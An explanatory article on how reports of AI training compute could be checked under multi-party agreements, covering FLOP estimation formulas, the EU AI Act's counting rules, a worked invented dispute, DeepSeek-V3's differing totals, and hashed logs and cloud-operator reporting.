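# Verifying conflicting reports of AI compute use and training runs in agreements with several parties

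## What is reported about AI training, by whom, and why reports disagree

Verifying AI compute means checking reports of how much computation went into training an AI model. ("Compute" means both computing power and the work it does.) An agreement that limits the largest training efforts, or only keeps a register of them, depends on such reports because a finished model contains no record of the computation used to train it. The reports come from AI developers, companies that run data centres, governments and outside observers, and they can differ by a factor of two even when nobody has lied. As of December 2026, no international regime exists to resolve these differences, though there are some domestic rules, some voluntary commitments and a growing number of proposals.

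### Training runs, FLOP and thresholds

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run is a continuous or linked series of computations that sets or changes those parameters. In each step, the chips run pieces of text or other data through the model, compare the output with the desired one, and adjust the parameters slightly. Text is split into fragments called tokens, and a large run processes trillions of them. Using the finished model to answer users' questions is called inference and does not change the parameters.

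The unit for this work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or one multiplication of two numbers. FLOP measure an amount, as litres do. FLOP per second measure a rate, and engineers use them to describe how fast a chip is. (Many papers write "FLOPs" for either, so a reader has to work out from the context which one the writer means.)

There are two common ways to estimate the compute of a run. An architecture-based estimate starts from the model and its data:

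training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual derivation of the factor of 6. When a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which calculates the adjustments to the parameters, takes about twice as much computation, bringing the total to about 6 operations per parameter per token. Training a model with 10^12 parameters on 10^13 tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, plus more for attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another.

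A hardware-based estimate starts from the machines:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak rate per chip × utilisation

Most of the difficulty with this second method comes from utilisation, the share of their peak rate that the chips achieve while running the job.

Governments would rather regulate what a model can do, but that is hard to know before it is built, so they use compute as a stand-in for capability and risk (*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, 2025). A compute threshold also spares smaller developers, because only a few companies can afford a frontier training run, and they make one or two a year. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds practical reasons for using compute. Frontier training needs enormous amounts of it, and the amount has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. The hardware fills large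 buildings that are hard to miss, and a few companies control most of it. Suppliers can also withhold chips, while nobody can withhold an algorithm that has leaked.

The stand-in is imperfect. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that a fixed threshold quickly becomes outdated when training compute grows this fast. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares existing threshold rules, found none that imposes a duty on inference, however much compute a company uses for it.

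### Rules and commitments in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. That rule is in force, and the Act has its own provisions for counting compute and for enforcement. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report runs above 10^26 FLOP, and cloud companies to report very large clusters, until a new order revoked it in January 2025. American duties now come from the states. The legal scholar Federico Fusco contrasts a voluntary federal process with binding duties in California, according to Biometric Update's summary of his comparison in *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* China's binding rules apply to companies that offer an AI service to the public. The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that regulators there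 can inspect training data and algorithms, but no independent evaluator has a continuing right of access during training.

Governments that have asked for compute figures have relied on what developers report. Ansari reviewed the EU, US and British approaches and found no independent technical means of checking whether reported figures were accurate or whether developers had disclosed every relevant run.

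The White House Accord on Super Intelligence does not fill that gap. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. It is a voluntary text about internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). A former US investment-security official, writing in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, noted that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls, wording that no one could enforce. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The auditor will examine model safety,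 and none of the published milestones concerns the amount of compute.

No international body checks compute declarations, and the United States and China so far have a dialogue on AI and little else. In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold regular talks on AI risks. The Straits Times, in *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, quoted Brookings fellow Kyle Chan calling an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". After meeting Xi Jinping in November, Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ reported in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) that he gave no details of their content or timing. The United Nations has a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and more than 30 countries have asked it to explore whether a new institution is needed,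 according to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*.

### Who can see what

A declaration is a formal report of compute use or a training run, made by a reporting party under a rule or agreement. Developers, data-centre operators, chip owners and states could all be reporting parties. Chip makers and outside observers would more likely supply evidence to the verifier, the person or body that checks a declaration. None of these reporting parties or evidence suppliers sees a whole training run.

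| Who | Knows at first hand | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, the training data, the logs of the run | Other developers' runs; much of the hardware it rents |
| Data-centre operator or chip owner | Number and type of chips, hours of use, power draw, network traffic | The model and data; chips that the same customer uses elsewhere |
| Chip maker | Shipments and first buyers | Resale, later location, use |
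| State | Sites on its territory and whatever its law obliges companies to report | Work inside a site without access; most of what happens abroad |
| Outside observer | Buildings, cooling equipment, power supply, public statements | Who used the chips, and for what |

Operators already keep many of the relevant records for billing and fraud detection, including, according to Ansari, chip-hours, chip types, network layout and power draw. But each operator's records cover only its own machines. A climate simulation can also draw as much electricity as a training run, so the two can be confused in power data. Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection would raise a false alarm.

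Outsiders can learn a lot about a data centre and still know little about the training runs inside it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimated in its entry *Colossus 2* (2026) that a data centre in Memphis held computing power equal to about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. It based the estimate on satellite and drone images, a model of the cooling equipment and company statements. The entry also names three companies that use the site's chips, but images of the roof cannot show how the work is divided among them.

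Sales records, by contrast, can show who owns chips but often not where the chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's counts of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them, but its catalogue of data centres, which covered only large and visible sites, gave the location of just 15%.

### Why peak rates say little about work done

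Chips sit idle for much of a training run, waiting for data from other chips or for a failed machine to restart. The usual measure of how fully chips are used, model FLOPs utilisation, counts only the operations that the model's mathematics requires and divides them by the number the chips could have performed at peak speed. All the percentages in the next two paragraphs are model FLOPs utilisation.

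*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends aiming for more than 40%, but real runs can fall far short. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own training, gives 21% for steady operation and 18% once the slow warm-up after restarts is averaged in. The Information reported about 11% for xAI across its fleet in recent weeks, citing a person who had seen an internal memo. That figure deserves less weight than one a developer published with its method.

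Failures during a rental can lower utilisation further. *MoFa* (2025), a paper on predicting training performance, cites 419 unexpected failures in 54 days when Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. An operator may bill for the hours when a cluster is idle. Beam's 18% is an average over executed steps, so it excludes these idle hours, and utilisation over the whole rental period would be lower.

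### An invented dispute

In this invented example, a treaty requires any training run above 10^26 FLOP to be declared. A developer says its run used 8.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put it below the threshold. The cloud operator reports that it rented the developer 40,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, for 60 days. A rival state claims the run used 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

A day has 86,400 seconds, so the most that the rented chips could have done is:

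40,000 × 60 × 86,400 × 10^15 = 2.07 × 10^26 FLOP

The operator's figure of 2.07 × 10^26 is twice the threshold and more than two and a half times the developer's 8.0 × 10^25. The two reports need not contradict each other, because the operator reported a capacity and the developer reported an amount of work. Dividing the developer's figure by the operator's gives a utilisation of 38.6%, based on the developer's method of counting operations. That is believable for a well-run cluster.

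The published utilisation values don't show that the developer stayed below the threshold either. On the same rented chips, the run would cross 10^26 FLOP at a utilisation of 48.2%, less than ten percentage points above the declared figure. That gap is small compared with the spread of the published values, which run from 11% to a target of over 40%, so typical industry utilisation cannot settle the case. The rival state's figure of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP is also below the ceiling of what the chips could have performed, so the operator's report alone is not enough to refute it.

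### Four causes of disagreement

A discrepancy is a difference between two reports of the same thing, whatever its cause. Sometimes the reporters counted different things. The Beam developers left out recomputation, the extra work that chips do when the software discards intermediate results to save memory and later calculates them again. They also left out the core of the attention calculation, about 2% of their model's operations. A counter inside the chip would register both. Reporters also have to choose a peak rate, because a chip has a different peak for each number format. Beam's percentages use the peak rate for one 16-bit format.

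Even when parties agree on definitions, their reports can differ because of measurement error. The factor of 6 in the architecture-based estimate is an approximation, and *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the emissions from AI training, puts the true factor for language models between 5 and 8. Someone who uses 6 for a model whose true factor is 8 will, in good faith, understate the run's compute by a quarter.

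Reports can also differ because each party knows only part of what happened. If a developer rents chips from two operators, each operator's records are accurate but cover only part of the developer's compute use. In the invented dispute, the operator can vouch for 40,000 chips but doesn't know whether the developer also trained on others.

The remaining cause of disagreement is lying. The hypothetical developer gains from reporting a low figure, because a run above the threshold brings duties, and the rival state may gain from reporting a high one that burdens a competitor. But a motive to lie does not prove that a party lied. A figure that is a quarter too low looks the same whether it came from a wrong factor or a lie. Telling them apart requires evidence that the suspected party does not control, such as an independent instrument reading.

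### Correct, complete and binding

A party's declaration is correct if what it states is true, and complete if it includes everything the party had to declare. A verifier could confirm the developer's figure of 8.0 × 10^25 exactly, and the developer could still have left out a second run in another country. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) accordingly divides verification into checking the declared uses of compute and establishing that there are no undeclared ones, whether in known or hidden data centres. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) makes the same distinction in its proposal for auditors to confirm how AI companies divide their compute among different uses.

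Checking that a report is complete is probably harder than checking that it is accurate. A verifier can test a declared run against the run's records and hardware, but it has no records to start from for an undeclared run. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that finding hidden capacity is the first part of enforcement to fail as thresholds drop, because smaller facilities are harder to tell apart from ordinary buildings.

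Once a treaty defines which operations count, the invented run has one true total, though perhaps nobody will ever know it exactly. The treaty's duties can't depend on knowing that total, so the regime needs an authoritative figure, which it treats as true when deciding what duties apply, until someone revises it. Without such a figure, a developer could put off its duties for as long as it kept disputing the total. If the highest claim always prevailed, a rival state could impose duties on a competitor just by naming a large number.

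The authoritative figure need not be precise, because the only question under the invented treaty is whether the run exceeded 10^26 FLOP. A verifier could settle this by showing that utilisation stayed below 48.2%, counting operations as the treaty does, and that the developer used no other chips. The verifier would not need to learn whether the developer's figure of 8.0 × 10^25 FLOP was right.

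## Fixing what a report must count

The invented treaty does not yet define which operations count as part of a training run, so if two honest parties reported different totals, an inspector could not say which was right. The European Union had to write such a definition for the 10^25 FLOP threshold in its AI Act. A treaty could borrow much of it, though some of its choices are contestable and a few questions remain open.

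### The two formulas, term by term

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider (the Act's word for the company that puts a model on the market) may estimate compute from the hardware or from the model's architecture. The hardware-based formula is:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak rate per chip and U the average utilisation. If the number of chips changes during the run, the provider calculates each period separately and adds the results. One worked example in the guidelines is an image-generating model that took 200,000 chip-hours to train on Nvidia A100 chips. With a peak of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the total is about 10^23 FLOP.

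U is the term most open to argument. The Commission describes it only as the average percentage of GPU utilisation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an expert study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, defines it more precisely as the throughput a run achieves, as a share of the theoretical peak. It gives the usual range for language models as 20% to 60%.

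Using model FLOPs utilisation in the hardware formula can make the calculation circular, because a developer works out utilisation from an architecture-based count of operations. When the developer puts that utilisation into the formula, the number of chips, the time and the peak rate cancel out, leaving the original count. The 38.6% in the invented dispute came from dividing the developer's figure by the chips' capacity, so it is no evidence that the figure is right. The hardware formula gives a separate check only when someone has measured utilisation without relying on the developer's count.

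The architecture-based method multiplies the number of passes through the model by the number of operations in each full pass, forward and backward. For "some dense" large language models, the Commission accepts the familiar approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the total number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes out at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

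"Dense" means that every parameter is used to process every token. Many large models are sparse. The most common sparse design, mixture-of-experts, divides much of the model into groups of parameters ("experts") and sends each token through only a few of them. For these models, Erben and colleagues count only the active parameters, meaning those used to process a given token. The Commission's general method also leaves out the inactive experts, because they perform no operations on that token. The short formula is meant for dense models, so applying it unchanged to a sparse model will overstate the compute, sometimes many times over.

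The short formula also leaves out the part of attention's computation that grows with the context, the text the model reads at once. A footnote in the Commission's guidelines allows this if the number of parameters is much larger than one twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. Practically every language model meets this condition, since one with a billion parameters would fail only with a context of around 12 billion tokens. The footnote is probably a mistake. Kaplan and colleagues, whose 2020 paper on scaling laws the guidelines cite for the formula, compare the context with the model's width, the number of values that represent each token, which is usually in the thousands. For a model with a width of 16,000, the omitted computation is no longer small once the context approaches 200,000 tokens. A treaty that copied the footnote would let developers of such models leave a substantial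 amount of computation out of their reports.

### What the European Commission includes and leaves out

As a general rule, the Commission says providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This follows a recital in the AI Act that lists pre-training (the long initial run on a large body of data), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (shorter training afterwards, often for particular tasks). This broad count applies to the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. For the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, so one model can have two correct totals under the same guidelines.

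Synthetic data is training material generated by another model or an earlier version of the same one. If the data is not publicly accessible, the provider must count the forward passes that produced it, including those for samples it later discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. All 100 count because the developer needed them to find the 10. Publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt because a developer may be unable to tell it apart from other public text.

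A new model's total also includes the compute that trained any existing weights (parameters) it was built from, whether the developer averaged the weights of several models or started from the weights of one.

The Commission then lists what a provider may leave out, and warns that the list may change:

- evaluations and red-teaming (attempts to provoke harmful behaviour), so long as they only diagnose the model and do not improve it;
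- exploratory research and failed experiments, where only the lessons that people learned carried over into the model;
- the training of parent models in distillation, a technique in which one model learns from the outputs of another;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores the main model's answers;
- recomputation of activations (intermediate results) to save memory.

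Some of these exemptions are narrower than they look. The distillation exemption covers training the parent model but not running it to produce private training data. The exemption for failed data-generation experiments applies only if the developer discards all the results. If the developer keeps a few samples, the whole batch counts.

A single item in such a list, such as recomputation, can make a large difference to the total. Suppose the developer's software in the invented dispute repeated the whole forward pass to save memory. The forward pass takes 2 of the 6 operations per parameter per token, so the chips would perform 8 operations where the formula counts 6. A counter inside the chips would then read a third higher than the declaration, even though both were accurate.

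The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. However, the Commission bases its enforcement on the interpretation in the guidelines, and its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act appear not to have changed how compute is counted, since the law firm Paul, Weiss lists no such change in its summary, *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. The Commission's publication page for the guidelines is dated 18 July 2025 and mentions no later version.

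### Margins, rounding and number formats

Providers may estimate compute by any method, so long as in their best judgement the result is accurate within 30% of the reported estimate. The Commission allows this partly because compute is difficult to estimate before training has finished. Providers must still document their assumptions, method and uncertainties.

If the invented treaty had adopted the same margin, the developer's figure of 8.0 × 10^25 could represent any amount from 5.6 × 10^25 to 1.04 × 10^26, and the top of that range is over the 10^26 threshold. A developer could therefore estimate in good faith, meet the accuracy standard and still wrongly declare itself below the threshold. The whole range would stay under the threshold only if the reported figure were below about 7.7 × 10^25.

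The phrase "of the reported estimate" matters too. If the margin were 30% of the true value, a report of 8.0 × 10^25 would be acceptable for a run of up to 1.14 × 10^26. A treaty should therefore name the base of the percentage and state what happens when the range crosses the threshold. It could, for example, require a declaration whenever the upper end exceeds 10^26. In the invented dispute this would oblige the developer to declare the run, with no need to establish who is right about the total. (How large a difference between two reports should trigger an inquiry is a separate, statistical question.)

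A provider that notifies the Commission must give its compute to two significant figures, as in 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. This is sensible, since further digits would imply more precision than a 30% margin allows. But rounding can move a run to the wrong side of a threshold. A run of 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP rounds to 1.0 × 10^26, which no longer exceeds the invented limit. The treaty should apply its limit to the unrounded figure and use rounding only in the published report.

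Chips can work with numbers in 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits, and each halving of the bits typically doubles the peak rate. The Commission counts every floating-point operation equally, whatever its precision. Erben and colleagues agree, because for the same number of operations a model trained in 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained in 16-bit. Under equal counting, H in the hardware formula has to be the peak rate for the format that the run used. If the invented operator's 10^15 FLOP per second is a 16-bit rate and the developer trained in 8-bit numbers, the ceiling on what the rented chips could have done roughly doubles, from 2.07 × 10^26 to about 4.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

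Counting operations equally is harder when a model does much of its work in single bits or integers, which are not floating-point numbers. For one such design, Erben and colleagues suggest that the factor of 6 might fall to 0.16, which they get by dividing 6 by the design's saving in energy per operation, about 38-fold. The result reflects electricity use, which conflicts with their own advice to count operations equally. Training of this kind is uncommon, but a treaty that counts only floating-point operations would give developers a reason to adopt it. It would be safer to define the counted operation as a multiplication or an addition in any number format.

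### Where the expert study counts differently

Erben and colleagues proposed a rule meant to keep working as training techniques change. Under this rule, a computation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state.

The Commission's rule counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, but this test leaves it out. A data set generated by one model can usually train many others, so Erben and colleagues treat it like text written by people. They also doubt that an auditor could tell whether a data set contains synthetic material or which model made it. They concede that the AI Act's own recital supports counting this compute. The argument for counting it is that generation can take a great deal of compute and directly improves the model, so a threshold that ignores it will miss some of the most capable models. However,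 the compute may have been used years earlier, by another company, for other purposes. I do not think either argument settles the matter in principle, so the parties to a treaty have to choose a rule.

The gap is wider for combined models. Erben and colleagues consider a developer that joins ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. Under the Commission's rule on existing weights, the total is 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest component, 10^25 FLOP, because joining models seldom adds capabilities in proportion to their compute. They acknowledge that developers could exploit this default and that regulators might then have to add up all the components.

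Their study also compared the two formulas across 23 pairs of estimates. The hardware-based and architecture-based results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. A twofold gap is therefore unsurprising, even when no one disputes what happened. It is also too wide for the Commission's margin, because if one estimate is more than about 1.86 times the other, they cannot both be within 30% of the true value.

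Erben and colleagues propose requiring developers to report both estimates and comparing their geometric mean (the square root of their product) with the threshold. The study's annex instead recommends the harmonic mean, which gives a slightly lower result. With estimates of 7.9 × 10^25 and 1.1 × 10^26, the geometric mean is about 9.3 × 10^25, below the invented limit. Averaging is simple and always produces an answer, but if one estimate is right and the other wrong, the average is less accurate than the right one. Requiring both estimates is more useful, because a verifier who sees a large gap between them knows that something needs explaining.

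### DeepSeek-V3: one model, several totals

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its model V3 in December 2024 with an unusually detailed technical report. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and its pre-training used 14.8 trillion tokens. The short formula gives two very different results:

- with active parameters: 6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP
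- with total parameters: 6 × 671 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 = 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP

The EU threshold of 10^25 lies between them. An official who took the formula's "total number of model parameters" literally would presume that V3 posed systemic risk, unless they noticed that the formula is for dense models.

If DeepSeek's reported chip-hours are right, the total-parameter figure of 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP is too high. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips but about the same peak rate. Erben and colleagues give the cluster size as 2,048 chips, so the work would have taken about 57 days. They put the H100's peak at close to 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit numbers, with 8-bit typically twice as fast. At full speed throughout, the chips could have performed about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP in 16-bit or 2.0 × 10^25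 in 8-bit, and the total-parameter figure is three times the higher of these.

The active-parameter figure implies a utilisation of 33% against the 16-bit peak, or 16% against the 8-bit peak. DeepSeek did much of the training in 8-bit, so the proper value lies somewhere between. Both percentages are plausible, so the formulas agree, which is good evidence that the active-parameter figure is about right. But DeepSeek supplied the chip-hours as well as the parameters and tokens, so this agreement is not independent proof.

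Even the correct figure for the run might be lower than the Commission's cumulative total, which would also include the compute used to generate any private synthetic data. That extra compute would have had to be about twice the pre-training compute to put V3 over 10^25 FLOP.

The public dispute over V3's cost in January 2025 arose from the same lack of definition. DeepSeek had priced its chip-hours at an assumed rental rate of $2 each, which came to $5.576 million. Many commentators took this as the whole cost of building the model, and some took it as proof that a frontier AI company no longer needed much capital. Critics responded with estimates of what DeepSeek had spent on hardware. The research firm SemiAnalysis put the company's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, nearly 300 times DeepSeek's figure.

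These numbers do not conflict because they measure different things. The $5.576 million is the rental value of the chips for one final training run, and DeepSeek stated that this figure excludes earlier research and experiments. The $1.6 billion is an estimate for equipment that serves many runs, experiments and users over several years. One could still doubt the chip-hours DeepSeek reported, but the size of its fleet neither confirms nor refutes them. A treaty could cause the same dispute if one article uses "compute" to mean the amount used by a single run and another uses it to mean a company's capacity.

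### The invented run under different rules

In the invented dispute, the developer now discloses that its model is dense, with 400 billion parameters, and that it trained on 33 trillion tokens. The architecture-based estimate is:

6 × 400 × 10^9 × 33 × 10^12 = 7.9 × 10^25 FLOP

This is within about 1% of the declared 8.0 × 10^25 and supports the developer's figure, provided that the parameter and token counts are true. But the developer also used 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP to generate private synthetic data, and left that out of the declaration because the treaty did not mention it. Including it brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the limit.

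Whether the run crosses the threshold also depends on whether discarded samples count. Suppose the developer kept one sample in ten. If only the kept samples count, they add 0.3 × 10^25 and the run stays below the threshold.

| What the treaty counts | Total for the invented run |
|---|---|
| Training on the 33 trillion tokens | 7.9 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Training, plus generation of the synthetic samples kept | 8.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
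| Training, plus generation of all synthetic samples | 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Training, plus a full repeat of the forward pass to save memory | 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP |

Everyone in this table reported honestly and measured competently. The developer's duties depend on a choice that the treaty's drafters failed to make, and a verifier who made it now would be changing the rules after the run.

The rival state's figure of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP remains unexplained. Even if the treaty required counting all the synthetic data and a fully repeated forward pass, the total would be about 1.4 × 10^26. The rival state must therefore have used different facts, made a poor estimate, or exaggerated.

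### What the parties must settle in advance

A treaty could adopt most of the Commission's list with few changes. It could also fix the number format for each peak rate and define what the margin is measured against. The rules for counting reinforcement learning, continuous training and shared runs need more work.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, receives scores for its attempts and adjusts its parameters to score better. The attempts are forward passes, much like ordinary use of the model, and can use more compute than the updates. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11. A rule that counted only the updates would miss more than 99% of the compute. Their test includes the search because the games depended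 on the model's state at the time. The Commission's general rule would presumably include it too, although its list of examples does not mention reinforcement learning.

This matters more as developers shift compute towards the later stages of training. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek used about 20% of the training compute for its reasoning model R1 after pre-training, and they admit that outsiders know little about how such stages work. A treaty should state that compute used for a model's attempts at training tasks counts even if they don't lead to an update, and it should specify whether compute used to run the model that scores them also counts.

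Some small items don't need their own entries. Preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP for the open model Tülu 405B, compared with about 4 × 10^25 for the original training. Erben and colleagues would excuse developers from tracking such items in detail if together they make up less than 20% of the total. But an omission of that size can matter near a threshold. If the invented developer's 8.0 × 10^25 FLOP were only four-fifths of its compute, its total would be 10^26. A treaty could shrink the exemption as the declared figure approaches the limit.

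Continuous training makes it hard to say when a run ends. The Commission avoids this problem by counting compute over a model's whole life, from the start of the large pre-training run through all later development by the provider or on its behalf, even after release. Providers estimate the total before that run starts. If the estimate is below the threshold, they keep monitoring and must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing it or learning that they will. A treaty could count compute the same way, but it would need a rule for when an updated model becomes a new one. Otherwise, a developer could restart the count by renaming the model.

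When several firms work on one model, its total training compute can go unreported. According to the European Commission, a firm that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. This test exempts thousands of small firms that adapt existing models. If the invented treaty relied on the same test alone, a second firm could add 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to a model that had already taken 8.0 × 10^25, and neither firm would have to declare the combined 1.05 × 10^26.

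The treaty therefore has to tie the count to the model and its chain of weights, whichever firms did the work. One firm would declare the total, and every other firm would have to give it a figure for its own share. Suppliers of private synthetic data should have the same duty, because a developer that buys data or generates it through another company's service cannot see the hardware that produced it. The treaty also needs a default estimate for suppliers that refuse to give a figure, for example 2 operations per active parameter for each token generated, and a rule on who must supply the parameter count.

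## Collecting reports from several sources and testing whether they conflict

Two parties can agree on which operations count and still report different totals for the same training run. The verifier then has to determine where the reports differ and whether the gap is larger than ordinary measurement error would produce. Both are easier if the treaty sets the form of the reports before the first run, because badly designed reports will differ even when everyone is honest.

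### Declarations that can be matched

In the invented dispute, one report gives 8.0 × 10^25 FLOP for a new model and another gives 40,000 chips rented for 60 days. Nothing in either report shows that they concern the same work. A shared run code would link them. The verifier would issue the code before the run starts, the developer would pass it to every operator it rents from, and all of them would include it in their reports. If an operator reports a large job under a code that no developer has declared, or under no code at all, the verifier may have found an undeclared run.

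Chips and sites also need codes. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes a central registry of chip serial numbers and owners, run by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency. Officials could compare other reports with the registry and look for chips that are not where they should be. Serial numbers alone are not proof. According to a 2026 US indictment, smugglers misled inspectors about which equipment they were inspecting, so inspectors also need a way to confirm that a working chip matches its label.

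The reports must also cover the same period. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, and an operator that reports every half-year starts a 60-day run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP on 1 December. At a steady pace, 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP would fall in the first report and 5.8 × 10^25 in the second, so both would be below the threshold even though the whole run exceeds it. Daily totals in one time zone would avoid this problem, because the verifier could add them up over any period.

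Finally, the parties should report the numbers behind their totals, because a verifier who sees only the totals cannot rule out a miscount of the chips. In the invented dispute, the operator now produces its logs, which show that the chips ran at an average of 48% of their peak rate. Multiplying the ceiling of 2.07 × 10^26 FLOP by 48% gives 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, almost exactly the threshold. The developer still reports 8.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Both agree on the number of chips, the days and the peak rate, so the whole gap comes from utilisation, which is 48% in the operator's logs and 38.6% as implied by the developer's total.

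A pair of reports might contain the following:

| Item | From the developer | From the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Shared run code | The same code, for every job |
| Chips | Number and type at each site | Serial numbers and site code |
| Time | Start and end of each job | Chip-hours for each day |
| Peak rate | Number format used in training | Peak rate for each format |
| Utilisation | Value, method and operations counted | Value, method and operations counted |
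| Model | Parameters (total and active), tokens | Nothing |
| Error | Standard error and how the developer estimated it | Standard error and how the operator estimated it |

### Lodging logs before anyone disagrees

Once a dispute begins, each party knows which numbers would help its case and can easily edit the logs on its own computers. Cryptographic hashes make such edits detectable. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file. Changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

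On each day of the run, the developer and the operator would each compute the hash of that day's log and send the hash to the verifier, who would record when it arrived. The logs would stay where they are. If a dispute arose, the parties would hand over the logs and the verifier would compute the hashes again. A match would show that nobody had changed the log since the verifier received its hash.

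A few refinements cost little:

- Each party adds a long random number to its log before hashing, so that nobody can guess the contents and test the guess against the hash.
- Each log begins with the previous day's hash, which makes it obvious if a day is missing.
- A party hashes each hour separately and then hashes the list of 24 results. It can then reveal one disputed hour and keep the other 23 private.

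A hash proves that a log is old, but the log may have been false from the start. Even so, a dishonest developer would have to choose its false numbers during the run, before it knew what the operator would report or which hours the verifier would ask about. To check whether the entries were true, the verifier needs other evidence, such as readings from sensors at the data centre.

Hashes can also limit how much a party has to store. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier randomly sample the hashes a party has provided, so that the party keeps only the matching data for later analysis. They are more concerned about leaks of sensitive data than about cost, since they estimate that storing the data a deployed model processes adds about 0.01% or less to the cost of processing it. To reduce the risk of leaks, they also suggest deleting data after a short time, perhaps days, if no discrepancy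 has appeared. That would be too soon for the logs of a training run if the other party's report is not due for months. The treaty should require parties to keep these logs until the deadline for challenging a declaration has passed.

### What cloud operators can report

When a developer rents chips for a training run, the cloud operator is the obvious second source. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) describes a scheme in which the developer tells the operator what it used the chips for, such as training several small models instead of one large one. The operator checks this against its own records and reports any inconsistency to the regulator. It would otherwise keep the detailed records to itself, which protects the developer's secrets but leaves the regulator dependent on the operator's diligence.

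Avellar and Grunewald set out a more regular procedure. They wrote it for US chip exports, but suggest that such methods could also help to monitor international agreements. The operator collects each customer's allocation logs and billing records and applies the hardware-based formula to each job. It then adds up the results for each customer, checks the total against the chip-hours it billed, and reports the total twice a year to the Bureau or an accredited auditor. Foreign data centres with US Data Center Validated End User authorisation must already keep inventory logs and report every six months.

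Utilisation is again the weak term in the formula. Avellar and Grunewald would let an operator that cannot measure utilisation assume a default value or infer compute from power use. In the invented dispute, a default of 40% would give 8.3 × 10^25 FLOP and a default of 50% would give 1.04 × 10^26, so whoever chose the default would decide whether the run crossed the threshold. The check against billed hours can catch a missing job but not a wrong utilisation figure. A report should therefore state whether the operator measured or assumed utilisation, and an assumed value should never count as evidence against a developer's measurement.

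The verifier also has to know who the customer is, because a developer may rent through subsidiaries or from several operators. For high-risk chip sales, Avellar and Grunewald propose that the seller collect the buyer's registration number, the names of its owners, parent companies and directors, and the intended use and location of the computers. If operators used the same checks and a common customer code, the verifier could add up what one corporate group had rented from all of them. Ansari describes a proposal in which operators would track a customer's accumulated chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

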